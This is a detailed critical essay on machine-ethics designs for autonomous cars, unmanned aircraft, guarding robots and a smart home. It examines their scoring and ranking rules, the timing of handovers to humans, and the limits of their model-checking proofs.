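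Critics have long attacked Asimov's laws as a basis for machine ethics, and Alves and colleagues reply that they use theirs only to set priorities among the human and the two agents. But these laws leave the ethical agent little to do. Law 1 already requires the car to break a traffic rule if that would prevent harm, and law 2 forbids the car to obey an order to break one in any other case. The agent's orders can therefore change the outcome only where several options are both harmless and lawful. Its only other job is to call the driver.

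The agent might have to call the driver very often, because law 1 excludes any action that "may" cause harm, and almost any manoeuvre in traffic may. The law doesn't account for how likely or severe an injury would be, so a small chance of a bump from behind counts the same as a near certainty of running somebody over.

### Scores, messages and a right to refuse

Alves and colleagues' 2021 design uses numbers in place of the laws. They based it on utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one with the best balance of good over bad.

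 They took guidelines 1, 2, 5 and 7 of the German commission as the basis for the scores:

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Road users are safe | 10 |
| Passengers are safe | 10 |
| The car has respected the traffic rules | 9 |
| Minor damage to the car | −1 |
| Minor damage to an object, such as a traffic sign | −2 |

The ethical agent has its own beliefs about the scene, some ethical ("no possible harm to the road user") and some about traffic ("the light is green"). It also has a copy of the road rules and a set of plans. It uses all of these to pick out plans that fit the situation, and gives each plan one score from the table. It then compares two plans and recommends the higher-scoring one to the car. If they tie, the agent either tries another plan or warns both the human and the car, which then starts a handover. When the situation changes, the agent discards the scores and begins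 again.

Each message has five fields: sender, receiver, position on the road, recommended actions, and the scores behind them. A recommendation to brake at the second junction reads:

(ET, AV, RJ-2, {hit the brakes}, {u_i})

ET is the ethical agent, and u_i is the score of the winning plan. Including the score helps anyone who reconstructs the decision later, since the log would contain a reason as well as an instruction.

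The car's agent can accept the recommendation, ask for more information, or dismiss it. It asks by sending back a message with question marks in place of the actions and scores, and the ethical agent can reply with a plan it had passed over. The ethical agent is only an adviser, because the car's agent can ignore its recommendations, though Alves and colleagues call it a governor.

The right to refuse has some merit, because the ethical agent may be wrong about the scene. Waymo's school bus fault shows what can happen when a mistaken reason overrides a good rule. But the design does not specify what counts as a good ground for refusal. The car's agent decides using its beliefs, its perceptions and the traffic rules, so its most likely ground is that the advice breaks a traffic rule, and the ethical agent exists to give that kind of advice. Exchanging questions also takes time, which a car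 approaching a pedestrian may not have.

### Ten against nine, and ten against ten

Both worked examples start with a green light and a pedestrian hurrying across the junction. In the simpler one, nothing is behind the car. Braking scores 10 because it keeps the pedestrian safe, and driving on scores 9 because it follows the traffic rule, so the ethical agent recommends braking.

In the other scenario, a car is close behind. Braking still scores 10 for the pedestrian's safety, but driving on now also scores 10 for the passengers' safety, because the car behind might hit them if the agent brakes. The scores tie, so the agent calls the human.

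The tie depends on giving each plan a single score. A utilitarian would normally add up all the good and bad results of each plan, and the table of scores seems to invite that. If braking protects only the pedestrian, and driving on protects the passengers and also respects the rule, the totals are:

| | Brake | Drive on |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian safe | 10 | 0 |
| Passengers safe | 0 | 10 |
| Traffic rule respected | 0 | 9 |
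| Total | 10 | 19 |

Adding up the scores would make the car drive at the pedestrian. It can also make the car choose wrongly in the easy example, where nothing is behind the car. Braking there keeps the pedestrian and the passengers safe and scores 20, against 19 for driving on. But if the car would knock over a traffic sign as it stopped, braking would score only 18, so the car would drive on to spare the sign and obey the light. The German guideline that puts human life above property rules this out.

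Alves and colleagues do not add the scores, so their agent would not do this. But giving each plan a single score discards everything else that is known about the plan. The agent only checks which of two scores is larger, so replacing 10 and 9 with 1,000 and 1 would not change either example. In effect, the design ranks people first, then rules, then property. Using the next item in the ranking to break a tie would not help, because that item is respect for the rules, which again favours driving on.

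The scores don't measure how likely or how severe an injury is. In the tied example, braking risks a collision between two cars moving in the same direction, with seat belts, head restraints and a car body to protect the passengers. Driving on exposes the pedestrian, who has no such protection, to a direct hit. An agent that estimated both harms would nearly always brake. It might also brake a little less hard, if there was room, to give the driver behind more time.

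### Whether braking breaks a rule

In both examples, the car earns credit for obeying the traffic rules if it drives on, and Alves and colleagues write that a car that brakes at the green light does not respect a traffic rule. The Highway Code does not support this claim. In its *Light signals controlling traffic*, green means "you may go on if the way is clear", so a green light does not permit the car to drive on when a pedestrian is in the road.

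Other rules support the same point. Under rule 170, in The Highway Code's *Using the road (159 to 203)*, pedestrians who have started to cross a road have priority over a driver turning into it. Under rule 176, drivers should go forward on a green light only if they have room to clear the junction safely. According to the opening of The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, the rules never give anyone the right of way, and drivers should "always give way if it can help to avoid an incident". Rule 118, on emergencies, begins "Brake immediately".

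So driving on breaks several rules, while braking breaks none. If braking gets the nine points for respecting the rules, the totals in the tied example swap, giving 19 for braking and 10 for driving on. Either way, the outcome depends on whether the programmer has interpreted the green light correctly.

The car behind does not change this. Under rule 126, drivers should leave enough space to stop safely if the vehicle in front suddenly slows or stops, so the Code puts the main responsibility for a rear-end collision on the driver who follows too closely. Such a collision can still injure passengers' necks, so a sensible car would also track what is behind it and slow down earlier when somebody is tailgating.

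The rule-following agent would have passed this test without the ethical agent, because it has been proved not to enter a junction while a road user is crossing. If engineers added traffic lights to it and translated the Code's green-light rule as written, the car would stop for the pedestrian in both examples.

The case of a car at a red light with an ambulance behind it would be a fairer test of the design, because there the Code does forbid the helpful action. Staying put scores 9 for respecting the rule. Moving forward scores 10 if the designer counts the patient in the ambulance as a road user whose safety depends on the car moving, and the ethical agent then recommends crossing the line. That seems right at an empty junction, but safety always scores 10, so the agent would give the same advice to spare someone a tiny risk. The design still needs a threshold for how serious a risk must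 be to justify breaking a rule.

### Handing the dilemma to a person

There is a principled reason for the handover. The German commission held that technical systems cannot replace a responsible driver's moral judgement in a genuine dilemma, and Alves and colleagues conclude that such decisions should stay with a human. They add that the same person might choose differently on different days. This is true, but it is also a reason to doubt that the driver would be exercising judgement at all.

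A driver who has not been watching the road needs time to take over. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles on the subject in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. They report an earlier analysis of 520 cases in which study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. In the urgent situations they tabulate, the averages range from 1.88 to 3.70 seconds. In one experiment, drivers took longer when there was more traffic. The times have a long upper tail, so a sizeable minority of drivers need much longer than average.

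These times end when the driver first deliberately moves the wheel or brake, before the car has begun to slow. In the 2.72 seconds an average driver takes to do this, a car at 30 mph covers about 36 metres. If the car instead braked firmly straight away on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, it would stop in about 1.9 seconds and 13 metres.

Some figures are lower. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from four manufacturers' reports on 1,143 takeovers in real cars. Even then, the car travels 15 metres before the driver acts, which is further than it needs to stop by itself. Drivers who have very little time also tend to overreact and control the car less well.

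British law provides for a slower handover. Section 7 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* covers cars that can ask a "user-in-charge", a person in the vehicle who is able to drive, to take control. The government must set requirements designed to make the transition period long enough for that person to prepare and take over. The car must keep driving safely and legally throughout, and deal safely with a user who never responds. Under section 48, in the part headed *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), the user keeps immunity for how the car drives until the transition period ends.

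A car in the tied example would therefore still have to decide for itself, because it reaches the pedestrian during the transition period, while it is still responsible for the driving. Whether it keeps its speed or slows down before the person takes over, it has made a choice. Alves and colleagues do not specify what their car does in those seconds, which matters more to the pedestrian than anything else in the design. They read the German guideline about reaching a "safe condition" in an emergency as a reference to handover routines, although the guideline requires the vehicle to reach that condition without human help.

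The person in the car may also be unable to judge. While a self-driving car is in control, the Highway Code allows the user to look away from the road and watch something on the built-in screen, provided they stay awake, in the driving seat and ready to take over. A robotaxi may have no driver.

Handover makes more sense when the car is stationary or moving slowly. A driver stuck at a red light with an ambulance behind has time to understand the problem and decide whether to cross the line. A remote assistant could do the same for an empty car, although Waymo's assistant in Michigan gave the wrong answer to a much simpler question. When there is no time for a handover, the car needs a default response, and the obvious one is to brake in lane and tell the human afterwards.

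### From the design to a working agent

Alves and colleagues had not yet built the ethical agent in their 2021 paper. They planned to write it in Gwendolen, connect it to the rule-following agent and check it with AJPF. One property they wanted to prove was that whenever the ethical agent sends a certain recommendation, a given road user ends up safe. Because the car may refuse advice, they would also need to prove that it accepts every recommendation that protects a person.

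They also hoped to let one ethical agent oversee several cars, but foresaw that its recommendations to different cars at the same junction might conflict. Sharing an agent has some appeal after the tied example, since an agent in touch with both cars could tell the one behind to brake first.

In the 2021 design, ethical guidelines are meant "to obtain the necessary level of trust for the stakeholders", but the papers report no trial with passengers, pedestrians or regulators. The researchers did not ask any stakeholders whether the scores, the right of refusal or the handover would make them more willing to rely on the car. A pedestrian could reasonably dislike a system that treats her life and a possible whiplash injury as equal, and a driver could dislike one that hands him control two seconds before a collision.

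RoTRA, which Collenette and colleagues did build and run in simulation, would supply part of what the ethical agent lacks. They read the Code as allowing a driver to set aside nearly all of its rules when ethics requires it. They suggest that an ethical reasoner in the car could take RoTRA's list as one of its inputs, but they did not build this combination. The list would show whether a rule the car was about to break was a legal requirement or advice, which the single score of 9 does not record. They cite as examples of ethical reasoning the aircraft agent and a 2020 adaptation of it by Millán-Blanquel, Veres and Purshouse for cars in an unavoidable collision.

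The 2020 workshop paper closes with questions about oversight that the later design does not take up. Alves and colleagues ask who should regulate an ethical agent, such as an independent public body or a vehicle certification authority, and who should have access to a recorder of its decisions, like the black box in an aircraft. They also ask whether the software should learn from daily driving or have every scenario programmed in advance. This choice affects the proofs, because a model checker's result applies to the program it examined, and an agent that kept learning would need checking again after each change.

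## An unmanned aircraft that ranks emergency plans by ethical concern

Alves and colleagues started from an unmanned-aircraft agent built by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (2013). The agent obeys the Rules of the Air, aviation's counterpart to the Highway Code, as long as it has a lawful plan that works. If it runs out of such plans, it ranks the alternatives by the ethical concerns they might violate and carries out the least bad one. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) extended the work into a general framework for choosing plans.

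Society assumes that a human pilot will break the Rules of the Air if lives depend on it, so nobody writes this into the requirements for a piloted aircraft. An unmanned aircraft will break them only if somebody programs it to. The researchers hoped that a regulator such as the US Federal Aviation Administration could use proofs about the program as part of the evidence for certifying the aircraft.

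### When the agent uses the ranking

The researchers wrote the agent in Ethan, a language they made by extending Gwendolen, the BDI language of the car agent. The agent uses its ethical ranking only when no plan in its library applies, or when it has tried a plan and still has not reached its goal. To detect the second case, it records every plan it tries, and it does not pick the same plan again for the same goal.

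When no plans are left, the agent sends its goal to an external planner, such as a route planner, with a list of the ethical concerns that matter at that moment. The planner sends back new plans, each annotated with the concerns it risks violating, and the agent chooses among them. The agent does not send the planner its ranking, because the researchers preferred to keep it private.

Arkin's military governor can veto every proposed action because a robot can always hold its fire. An aircraft that is short of fuel has to come down somewhere, so a governor that vetoed every landing site would be useless. Ethan therefore allows an ethical violation when every alternative is at least as bad.

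Using the ranking only as a fallback also guards against faults like Waymo's with school buses. Ethan could abandon a working lawful plan only if an error made its lawful plans appear to have failed. For example, a faulty sensor might keep reporting an aircraft that had already gone.

But the same restriction means that Ethan would not help the ambulance at the red light. A car programmed this way would have a lawful plan that works, which is to wait for green and then continue its journey, so it would never rank its options. The researchers assume that ordinary plans are "ethical by default", but this one is not. An engineer could add a separate goal of letting ambulances through, but would have to foresee the problem first.

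### From concerns to an order of plans

An ethical concern, in Ethan, is a requirement that the agent may violate only when it has no better option. Dennis and colleagues start with four, beginning with the most serious to violate: do not harm people, do not harm animals, do not damage the aircraft itself, and do not damage property. These are too abstract for a planner to check. Moving ten metres to the left may endanger people when the aircraft is on the ground and be harmless when it is in the air. The designers therefore translate each concern into concrete outcomes for each context, which in the prototype is a phase of flight such as taxiing or landing. They write the result as:

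E(c, φ, i)

Here c is the context, φ is an outcome that would violate a concern in that context, and i is the rank of the violation, a whole number from 1 upwards. A higher rank means a worse violation. An ethical policy is the ranked list for one context, and the agent cannot change it.

To compare two plans, the agent starts at the highest rank where either plan has a violation and counts each plan's violations at that rank. The plan with fewer is more ethical. If the counts are equal, the agent moves down to the next rank, and if they are equal at every rank, the plans tie. One violation at rank 4 is therefore worse than any number of violations at rank 3.

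The first clause of the printed definition mistakenly compares the second plan's violations with each other instead of with the first plan's, a condition no plan can satisfy. The error is harmless because the second clause, which deals with counts, covers the same cases.

With a ranking like this, designers do not have to invent numbers for how much worse an injury is than a dented wing. But like the scores in the later car design, the ranks do not account for how likely or severe a violation is.

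### Three emergencies

The researchers worked out three scenarios from discussions with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. In one, the aircraft is lining up for take-off when its brakes fail. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, there are runway lights on both sides, and a member of the airport staff has strayed onto the ground to the right. The planner finds three routes:

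| Route | What it risks | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Hitting the runway lights (2), damaging its own aircraft (1) | {2, 1} |
| Turn right | Hitting a person (3), damaging its own aircraft (1) | {3, 1} |
| Continue straight on | Hitting the manned aircraft (4) | {4} |

The worst violations have ranks 2, 3 and 4, so the agent turns left.

Few people would disagree with that, but the ranks are debatable. The general list puts damage to the aircraft above damage to property, and here the order is reversed. This may be because other flights need the runway lights, but the researchers do not give a reason. They also rank a manned aircraft above a person on foot, presumably because there may be several people on board. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, later remarked that Ethan treats hitting people and hitting aircraft as separate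 matters although both are clearly about safety. In their view, researchers do not yet understand what should count as a single ethical feature.

In another scenario, an intruder aircraft approaches head on. The agent turns right, as the Rules of the Air require, but the intruder is still on a collision course. The agent has no other lawful plan, so it calls the planner. Breaking the turn-right rule or the rule to stay above 500 feet has rank 2, hitting objects on the ground has rank 3, and hitting an aircraft has rank 4. The planner offers three plans, each with the ranks of the ethical concerns it raises: a left turn {2}, a return to base {4} and an emergency landing {4, 3, 2}.

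The agent turns left, and the intruder matches the turn. The two remaining plans, an emergency landing and a return to base, both have a violation of rank 4, but the landing also has one of rank 3. The agent therefore chooses to return to base, and the plan works.

The left turn came first only because the planner had not marked it as a collision risk. That omission is hard to justify when another aircraft is approaching head on and has already failed to respond as it should. If the planner had added that risk, the left turn would have had {4, 2} and the agent would have returned to base straight away.

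In the last scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel and cannot find a safe place to land. The planner offers three unsafe ones:

| Landing site | What it risks | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Field with overhead power lines | Damaging critical infrastructure (4), hitting objects on the ground (3), breaking the low-flying rule (2), damaging its own aircraft (1) | {4, 3, 2, 1} |
| Field with people in it | Hitting people (5), breaking the low-flying rule (2) | {5, 2} |
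| Empty public road | Damaging critical infrastructure (4), breaking the low-flying rule (2) | {4, 2} |

The agent first eliminates the field with people, the only site with a rank 5 violation. The road and the power-line field each have one rank 4 violation, so the agent compares them at rank 3. Only the power-line field has a violation at that rank, so the agent chooses the road.

Adding up the ranks as if they were scores would also favour the road, which totals 6, compared with 7 for the people and 10 for the power lines. But if the road were blocked, an agent that added the ranks would land among the people, while Ethan would choose the power lines.

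### What the model checker proved

The researchers verified the intruder scenario with AJPF, the model checker that Alves and colleagues later used on the car program. They let the intruder appear or disappear at any moment and let each plan succeed or fail, so the search covered every order in which the agent might try the plans. They proved four properties, one for each concern. The property for hitting objects on the ground, which has rank 3, is:

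□ (believes its plan violates the rank 3 concern → believes every untried plan violates that concern or the rank 4 one)

Together, the four properties show that if the agent chooses a plan that violates a concern, every other untried plan violates one at least as serious. Each proof took 21 to 25 seconds on a desktop computer and explored 54 states. The proofs required the researchers to give the agent extra beliefs about which plans it had tried and which concerns those plans violated. They considered this undesirable because beliefs added for a proof can affect how the program runs. They also left open whether the method would scale to larger agents.

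The four properties cover each plan's worst violation but not how the agent breaks ties between plans. After the left turn fails, the agent should prefer returning to base, which has a violation of rank 4, to an emergency landing, which has violations of ranks 4, 3 and 2. An agent that chose the landing would still satisfy all four properties, because returning to base also has a violation of rank 4. Dennis and colleagues write that "further similar properties" can establish that the agent always chooses the most ethical option, but they do not list those properties.

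*Verifiable Machine Ethics* (Dennis, 2023), a set of lecture slides, describes a later check in which the plans were anonymous and the model checker went through every combination of concerns that they might violate. The aircraft always selected the least unethical plan, even when plans tied on their worst violation, a case that earlier checks had not covered.

In a different check, described in Dennis and Fisher's 2024 paper, the researchers fixed the plans and their consequences and varied which plans were available. An aircraft must make an emergency landing at one of four possible sites: a field with power lines, a field with people, an empty public road or an empty field. There are fifteen combinations with at least one site available. The model checker confirmed, among other things, that the aircraft lands on the road only if it cannot use the empty field.

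This version annotates the same road and power-line field more simply than the 2013 version did. Each now violates only the concern about property, so they tie, and the agent has no ethical reason to prefer the road.

### A ranking printed backwards

The 2013 paper includes an abridged version of the code for the brake scenario, and its ranks run in the opposite direction from those in the text:

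| Outcome to avoid | Rank in the text | Rank in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Damaging its own aircraft | 1 | 4 |
| Hitting airport hardware | 2 | 3 |
| Hitting people | 3 | 2 |
| Hitting a manned aircraft | 4 | 1 |

With the ranks in the code, turning left has violations of ranks 4 and 3, turning right has violations of ranks 4 and 2, and continuing straight on has one of rank 1. The agent would continue straight on, towards the manned aircraft. If that route were closed, it would turn right, towards the member of staff, because the two turns tie at rank 4 and only the left turn has a violation of rank 3. The left turn comes last, although it is the correct choice according to the text.

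The worst rank is 4 in both the text and the code for the intruder scenario, but this code would make sense if the worst were 1. One comparison rule cannot work in both directions. Dennis and colleagues report that their agent turned left, and Dennis gives the same outcome in her slides ten years later, so the mistake is probably in the printed listing and not in the program they ran.

An engineer could easily make the same mistake in a real aircraft, though, and a proof would not necessarily reveal it. Suppose the proof shows that the agent always chooses the plan with the least serious violations according to its own ranks. An agent with reversed ranks could taxi into another aircraft and still satisfy this property, because the property covers how the agent uses its ranks, not whether they are correct.

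A property can catch the mistake if its order of seriousness doesn't come from the agent's code. For the four properties from 2013, the researchers wrote out by hand which concerns were at least as serious as each of the others. If they had written such properties for the brake scenario, using the order in the text, the reversed agent would have failed. The model checker would have returned a counterexample in which the agent chose to risk hitting the manned aircraft when two untried plans did not carry that risk. But they proved the four properties only for the intruder scenario, and an engineer who copied the order from the faulty code would have copied the fault into the property too.

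Checks on particular scenarios do not use ranks. A pilot or a regulator can judge a statement such as "Do not land on a road if an empty field is available" without knowing how the agent compares plans. Dennis and Fisher treat such checks as closer to validation than to verification. An aircraft needs both validation and verification, and the scenario checks cover only situations that somebody has thought of.

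### Labels, contexts and probabilities

Ethan has no general planner. For each of the three scenarios, the researchers wrote a small substitute that returns fixed routes with fixed labels. A real planner would have to detect people in the field and predict that a left turn would hit the runway lights, and the proofs assume that it gets all this right. The abstract of the 2016 paper includes the necessary qualification that the agent chooses the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs".

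In 2018, Dennis and Fisher proposed a system in which several "evidential reasoners" would each assess the options for one feature, such as safety or privacy, and an "ethical arbiter" would use their findings to choose. Engineers could then verify the arbiter separately. They would still need another way to check whether the safety assessments were accurate, which is probably harder, as Waymo's incidents suggest.

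Despite the title of the 2013 paper, Ethan can deal with unforeseen circumstances only within contexts that its designers foresaw. The aircraft can also be in only one context at a time. If two contexts overlap, their policies may not combine into a single ranking. For example, if one policy ranked φ1 below φ2 and the other ranked φ1 below φ3, the agent could not compare a plan that violates φ2 with one that violates φ3. For unknown contexts, Dennis and colleagues suggest that each place could have its own agent, but they leave this for future work. The aircraft would send the local agent a general concern, such as not harming people, and receive a list of what would violate that concern there.

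The lack of probabilities is more serious, because it can make the agent choose badly even when every label is correct. Suppose in the brake scenario the left turn is blocked and the manned aircraft has almost cleared the runway. Going straight now carries a very small risk of a collision, while turning right will almost certainly hit the member of staff. The agent still turns right, because it treats any risk of a rank 4 violation as worse than a certain rank 3 violation.

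In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), Kolker, Fraga Pereira, Dennis and colleagues criticise the earlier ranking for assuming that the outcome of each action is certain. Their test case is an old puzzle about Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. If he waits two hours for his next delivery, he has a 60 per cent chance of dying in each hour, so his chance of surviving is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. If he steals the insulin, he and Carla each have a 25 per cent chance of dying.

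Ethan's method would handle this case badly. Both plans risk a death, but stealing also violates a lesser concern about property. If "do not let anyone die" counts as one concern, the agent therefore tells Hal to wait.

Kolker and colleagues instead use hypothetical retrospection, a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson in which the decision-maker imagines looking back on the choice from each possible outcome. A bad outcome counts against an action if another action could have avoided it and was less likely to do the same kind of wrong. The planner prefers the action least likely to lead to an outcome that counts against it. It can apply several moral theories at once, and stakeholders can rank them if they wish. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) had already applied the procedure to single decisions, and this planner extends it to sequences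 of actions. Ethan's designers had not automated even the labels, and this planner needs someone to supply probabilities.

Simpler systems still rank options by their worst violation. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) cites the 2016 paper and uses almost the same comparison in a proposal for training language models. Its program counts each action's violations at every priority level and decides at the highest level where the counts differ. Like Ethan, the program relies on its labels, so it could approve a manipulative message wrongly labelled as non-manipulative.

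When two actions tie, Drechsler and Plump's program reports that its ethical model cannot decide, so that a person can be asked or another property added. They think a tie-breaker chosen at random would give a false impression of certainty. Ethan could usefully report ties too, but an aircraft low on fuel may not have time to wait for a person's answer, so it would also need a default.

The researchers chose Ethan's concerns and ranks themselves. The 2013 paper does not report that any regulator examined the proofs, or that anyone asked passengers, pilots or people living under a flight path what they thought of the ranking. A regulator could still examine the agent, since its code comes with the current release of the verification tools, according to *The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024* (Dennis, 2024), though the manual does not explain how to use the code.

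## A robot that guards a person and a smart home that would not evacuate

The designers of the aircraft agent wrote by hand what each emergency plan would put at risk. A robot from the Bristol Robotics Laboratory predicts the risks itself by simulating each action before it chooses one. Dennis and Fisher helped to prove that the robot's choices follow its code of ethics. They also worked on a smart home whose ethics seemed sensible but would have left people inside a burning house at night. Neither machine has anything like a highway code to follow, so its behaviour depends almost entirely on the principles its designers chose.

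### Simulating each action first

Suppose a robot and a person are both heading for a hole that the person has not noticed. The robot would be safe if it stood still or turned left. If it turned right, it would probably bump into her, which an ordinary safety rule forbids, but the bump might keep her out of the hole. The robot must predict her path as well as its own to find this out.

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an ethical robot*, describe a robot that makes this prediction with a component they call a consequence engine. The engine simulates every available action and evaluates the outcome for the person and the robot. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, give example scores of 0 for a safe outcome, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into the hole. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action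 that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action with the lowest score for the person. Here it would turn right, because a collision is less bad than a fall.

The team tested the idea on small wheeled robots called e-pucks. One e-puck stood in for the person, and the hole existed only in software. The guarding robot kept the stand-in out of the hole in every run. The team then added a second stand-in and timed the runs so that the robot would detect both at about the same time. In a blog post, Winfield (2014) reports 33 of these runs. The robot saved one stand-in in 16 of them, both in 3 and neither in 14, although it had time to save one. Videos showed that the robot sometimes dithered, in Winfield's word, by starting towards one stand-in and then turning when it detected the other, so that it reached neither in time.

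The team had deliberately left out a rule about whom to save, partly because they thought ethicists should write it. But they didn't need an ethicist to decide that saving one person is better than saving none. A rule to continue a rescue already begun would probably have prevented many of the 14 failures without ranking one person above the other.

### A layer that can add options

In 2019 Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, moved the idea to NAO robots, which are small humanoids, and put the ethics in a separate layer. This layer sits between the software that proposes tasks, such as walking to an object, and the software that turns a task into movements. About once a second, it goes through four steps:

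1. It simulates each proposed task. The simulation assumes that the person walks straight towards an object, does not know which objects are dangerous, and stops within half a metre of the robot.
2. It measures how close each task would leave the person and the robot to danger, and how close the robot would get to its objective.
3. If every task leaves the person too close to danger, a planner adds three more. Each is a point on the person's path where the robot could intercept her.
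4. It compares all the tasks and passes on the best one.

Governors like Arkin's can evaluate only the options they are given. The planner in the third step removes this limitation, at least where its designers have foreseen the kind of help people will need.

The comparison in the last step follows Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. A robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey humans unless that conflicts with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. The layer therefore first compares how far each task keeps the person from danger. If two tasks tie, it compares how well they carry out the person's order, and if they tie again, how far they keep the robot from danger. Bremner and colleagues use the laws as a test code because they are simple and well known, but do not consider them viable for real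 robots.

Ties are common because the layer treats all distances beyond a threshold as equally good. In most of the trials, the threshold for danger was 1.5 metres. Two tasks that would leave the person 1.6 and 2 metres from danger tie. Below the threshold, farther is better, so 1.2 metres beats 1 metre. Without a threshold, the robot would disobey an order just to keep the person a few unnecessary centimetres farther from danger. Choosing the threshold therefore means deciding how safe the person must be for obedience to count.

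Earlier versions of the robot combined the measurements into one weighted total. Bremner and colleagues stopped doing this because people found it hard to see why one total ranked above another, and because a model checker cannot search through an unlimited range of numbers.

### Five trials with two humanoids

The researchers set up an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres with two objects, a dangerous one called A and a safe one called B. One NAO robot had the ethical layer, and a slower one stood in for the human. They report five trials:

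| The "human" | The robot's original objective | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Stands still | A, by its own choice | Went to B, protecting itself |
| Stands still | A, on the human's order | Went to A |
| Walks towards A | B | Intercepted the human, then went to B |
| Walks towards A | A, on the human's order | Intercepted the human, then went to A |
| Walks towards A, with an extra tie-break rule | B | Intercepted the human nearer to A, then went to B |

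In each case the robot did what Asimov's laws require. In the third trial it misjudged its walking time and arrived from the side, but it kept updating its plan and still stopped the human. The fifth trial added a rule that favoured points where the robot would have longer to wait, which left room for such errors. The robot was already standing on the path when the human arrived. The researchers had also lowered the danger threshold to 1 metre. At 1.5 metres, the self-protection rule would have made the robot choose the earlier point before the extra rule applied.

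The paper describes one trial of each type, which it presents as representative of several, so it gives no success rate to compare with the e-puck figures. No trial had two people in danger, so we do not know whether the newer robot would also waver between them. Cameras around the arena tracked both robots and the objects. The researchers told the robot which object was dangerous, which a robot in a kitchen would have to work out for itself.

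The layer also keeps a log, called an ethical black box after aircraft recorders. For each decision, it records the positions, the options, their measurements, the agent's beliefs, the rule applied and the result of each comparison. The researchers used these logs to reconstruct the robot's decisions in all five trials. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) followed up with a draft open standard for such recorders, meant for people who investigate accidents and near misses.

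Bremner and colleagues expect that stakeholders will trust a robot more if they can check its reasons against their own ethics. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Robots stood in for all the humans in the trials, and the paper does not report showing the logs to anyone who might have to live with such a robot.

### What the model checker proved

In 2015 Dennis and colleagues made the first attempt at a proof, modelling the two-person e-puck experiment as a five-by-five grid. In their model the first human never fell into the hole and the second fell into it about 72 per cent of the time, so at least one always survived. With the physical robots, both humans had fallen into it in 14 of 33 runs. The researchers attributed the difference mainly to the crude grid, where the robot could reach any square in one step and always began by jumping to a far corner.

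They had more success when they checked the consequence engine without the grid. They gave it four actions and let the model checker attach every combination of four bad outcomes to them. The model checker proved that if the engine selects an action that drops a human into the hole, every other action would do the same.

For the NAO robot, Bremner and colleagues used the same approach on the part of the ethical layer that compares tasks. They wrote a tool that translates this part from Python into a form the model checker AJPF can search, which reduces the risk of human copying errors. The model checker then supplied every possible result of every comparison. With two tasks, it took under a minute per law to prove that the robot breaks the law only if the other task is worse under a higher-ranking law or at least as bad under the same law.

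With three tasks, the researchers stopped the search after a week. They finished it only by adding assumptions, mainly that if task 1 is safer than task 2, and task 2 is safer than task 3, then task 1 is safer than task 3. Each proof then took between 64 and 76 hours. Without the assumptions, the model checker also has to consider circular rankings, where no task is best and the layer selects nothing. Real distances cannot form such a circle, so the assumptions seem reasonable. The researchers also suggest a monitor that would raise an alarm if a robot in use violated them.

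Bremner and colleagues consider three tasks sufficient for the model checking because the planner adds three, but the robot in the trials chose among five, since the original two remained available. The result very probably extends to five, because the layer compares tasks in pairs, but the model checking did not establish this. The proofs also cover only the case where the human has given an order. The formula printed for the first law reverses the two tasks, if we read its symbol as the paper explains it. The explanation in words is correct, so this is probably a misprint.

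### The smart home and double effect

*Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) presents Juno, an agent that can apply different ethical theories and adjust its values to the situation. In the paper's example, Juno runs a smart home, where it can turn on the lights, switch on a games console or evacuate the house.

One version of the smart home agent is utilitarian, and another follows Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody may be used merely as a means. The Kantian version will switch on the console to keep the children quiet while a parent wraps their presents, because the children benefit from the presents, but not so that the parent can watch television. The researchers proved that if either version believes there is a fire, it eventually tries to evacuate the house.

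They also tried the principle of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology and deals with actions that have both good and bad effects. Dennis and Fisher described in 2024 what went wrong. In their version, an action is permissible only if it meets five conditions:

1. The action is not bad in itself.
2. None of its intended consequences is bad.
3. At least one of its intended consequences is good.
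4. No bad consequence is the means to a good one.
5. The good consequences outweigh the bad ones.

The fourth condition is the distinctive one. The philosopher Philippa Foot compared diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five with killing one person to give their organs to five others. Only the organ donor's death is a means to saving the five. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, suggest testing for this by removing whoever or whatever is involved in the bad effect and checking whether the good effect can still happen. Diverting the trolley still saves the five if nobody is on the side track, but the five patients die if there is no donor.

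### Why nobody leaves the house

In the example, there is a fire and it is dark. The model contains a short chain of causes. Turning on the lights means that the lights are on, which lets people see. If people can see and the home attempts an evacuation, they leave the house, and then they are safe. The lights being on is worth −1, because they use resources, and people being safe is worth +10. The home has four options:

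| Option | What happens | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Do neither | People stay in the house | 0 |
| Turn on the lights only | People can see but stay in the house | −1 |
| Attempt an evacuation only | People cannot see their way out | 0 |
| Do both | People see, leave and are safe | 9 |

Doing both is obviously right, and a utilitarian agent would choose it. But with the lights off, people could not see, leave or be safe. The lights being on, which counts as a bad consequence, is therefore a means to a good one, and the fourth condition forbids that. The other three options fail the fifth condition because their totals are not above zero. Juno does nothing when no action is permissible, so people remain inside the dark house.

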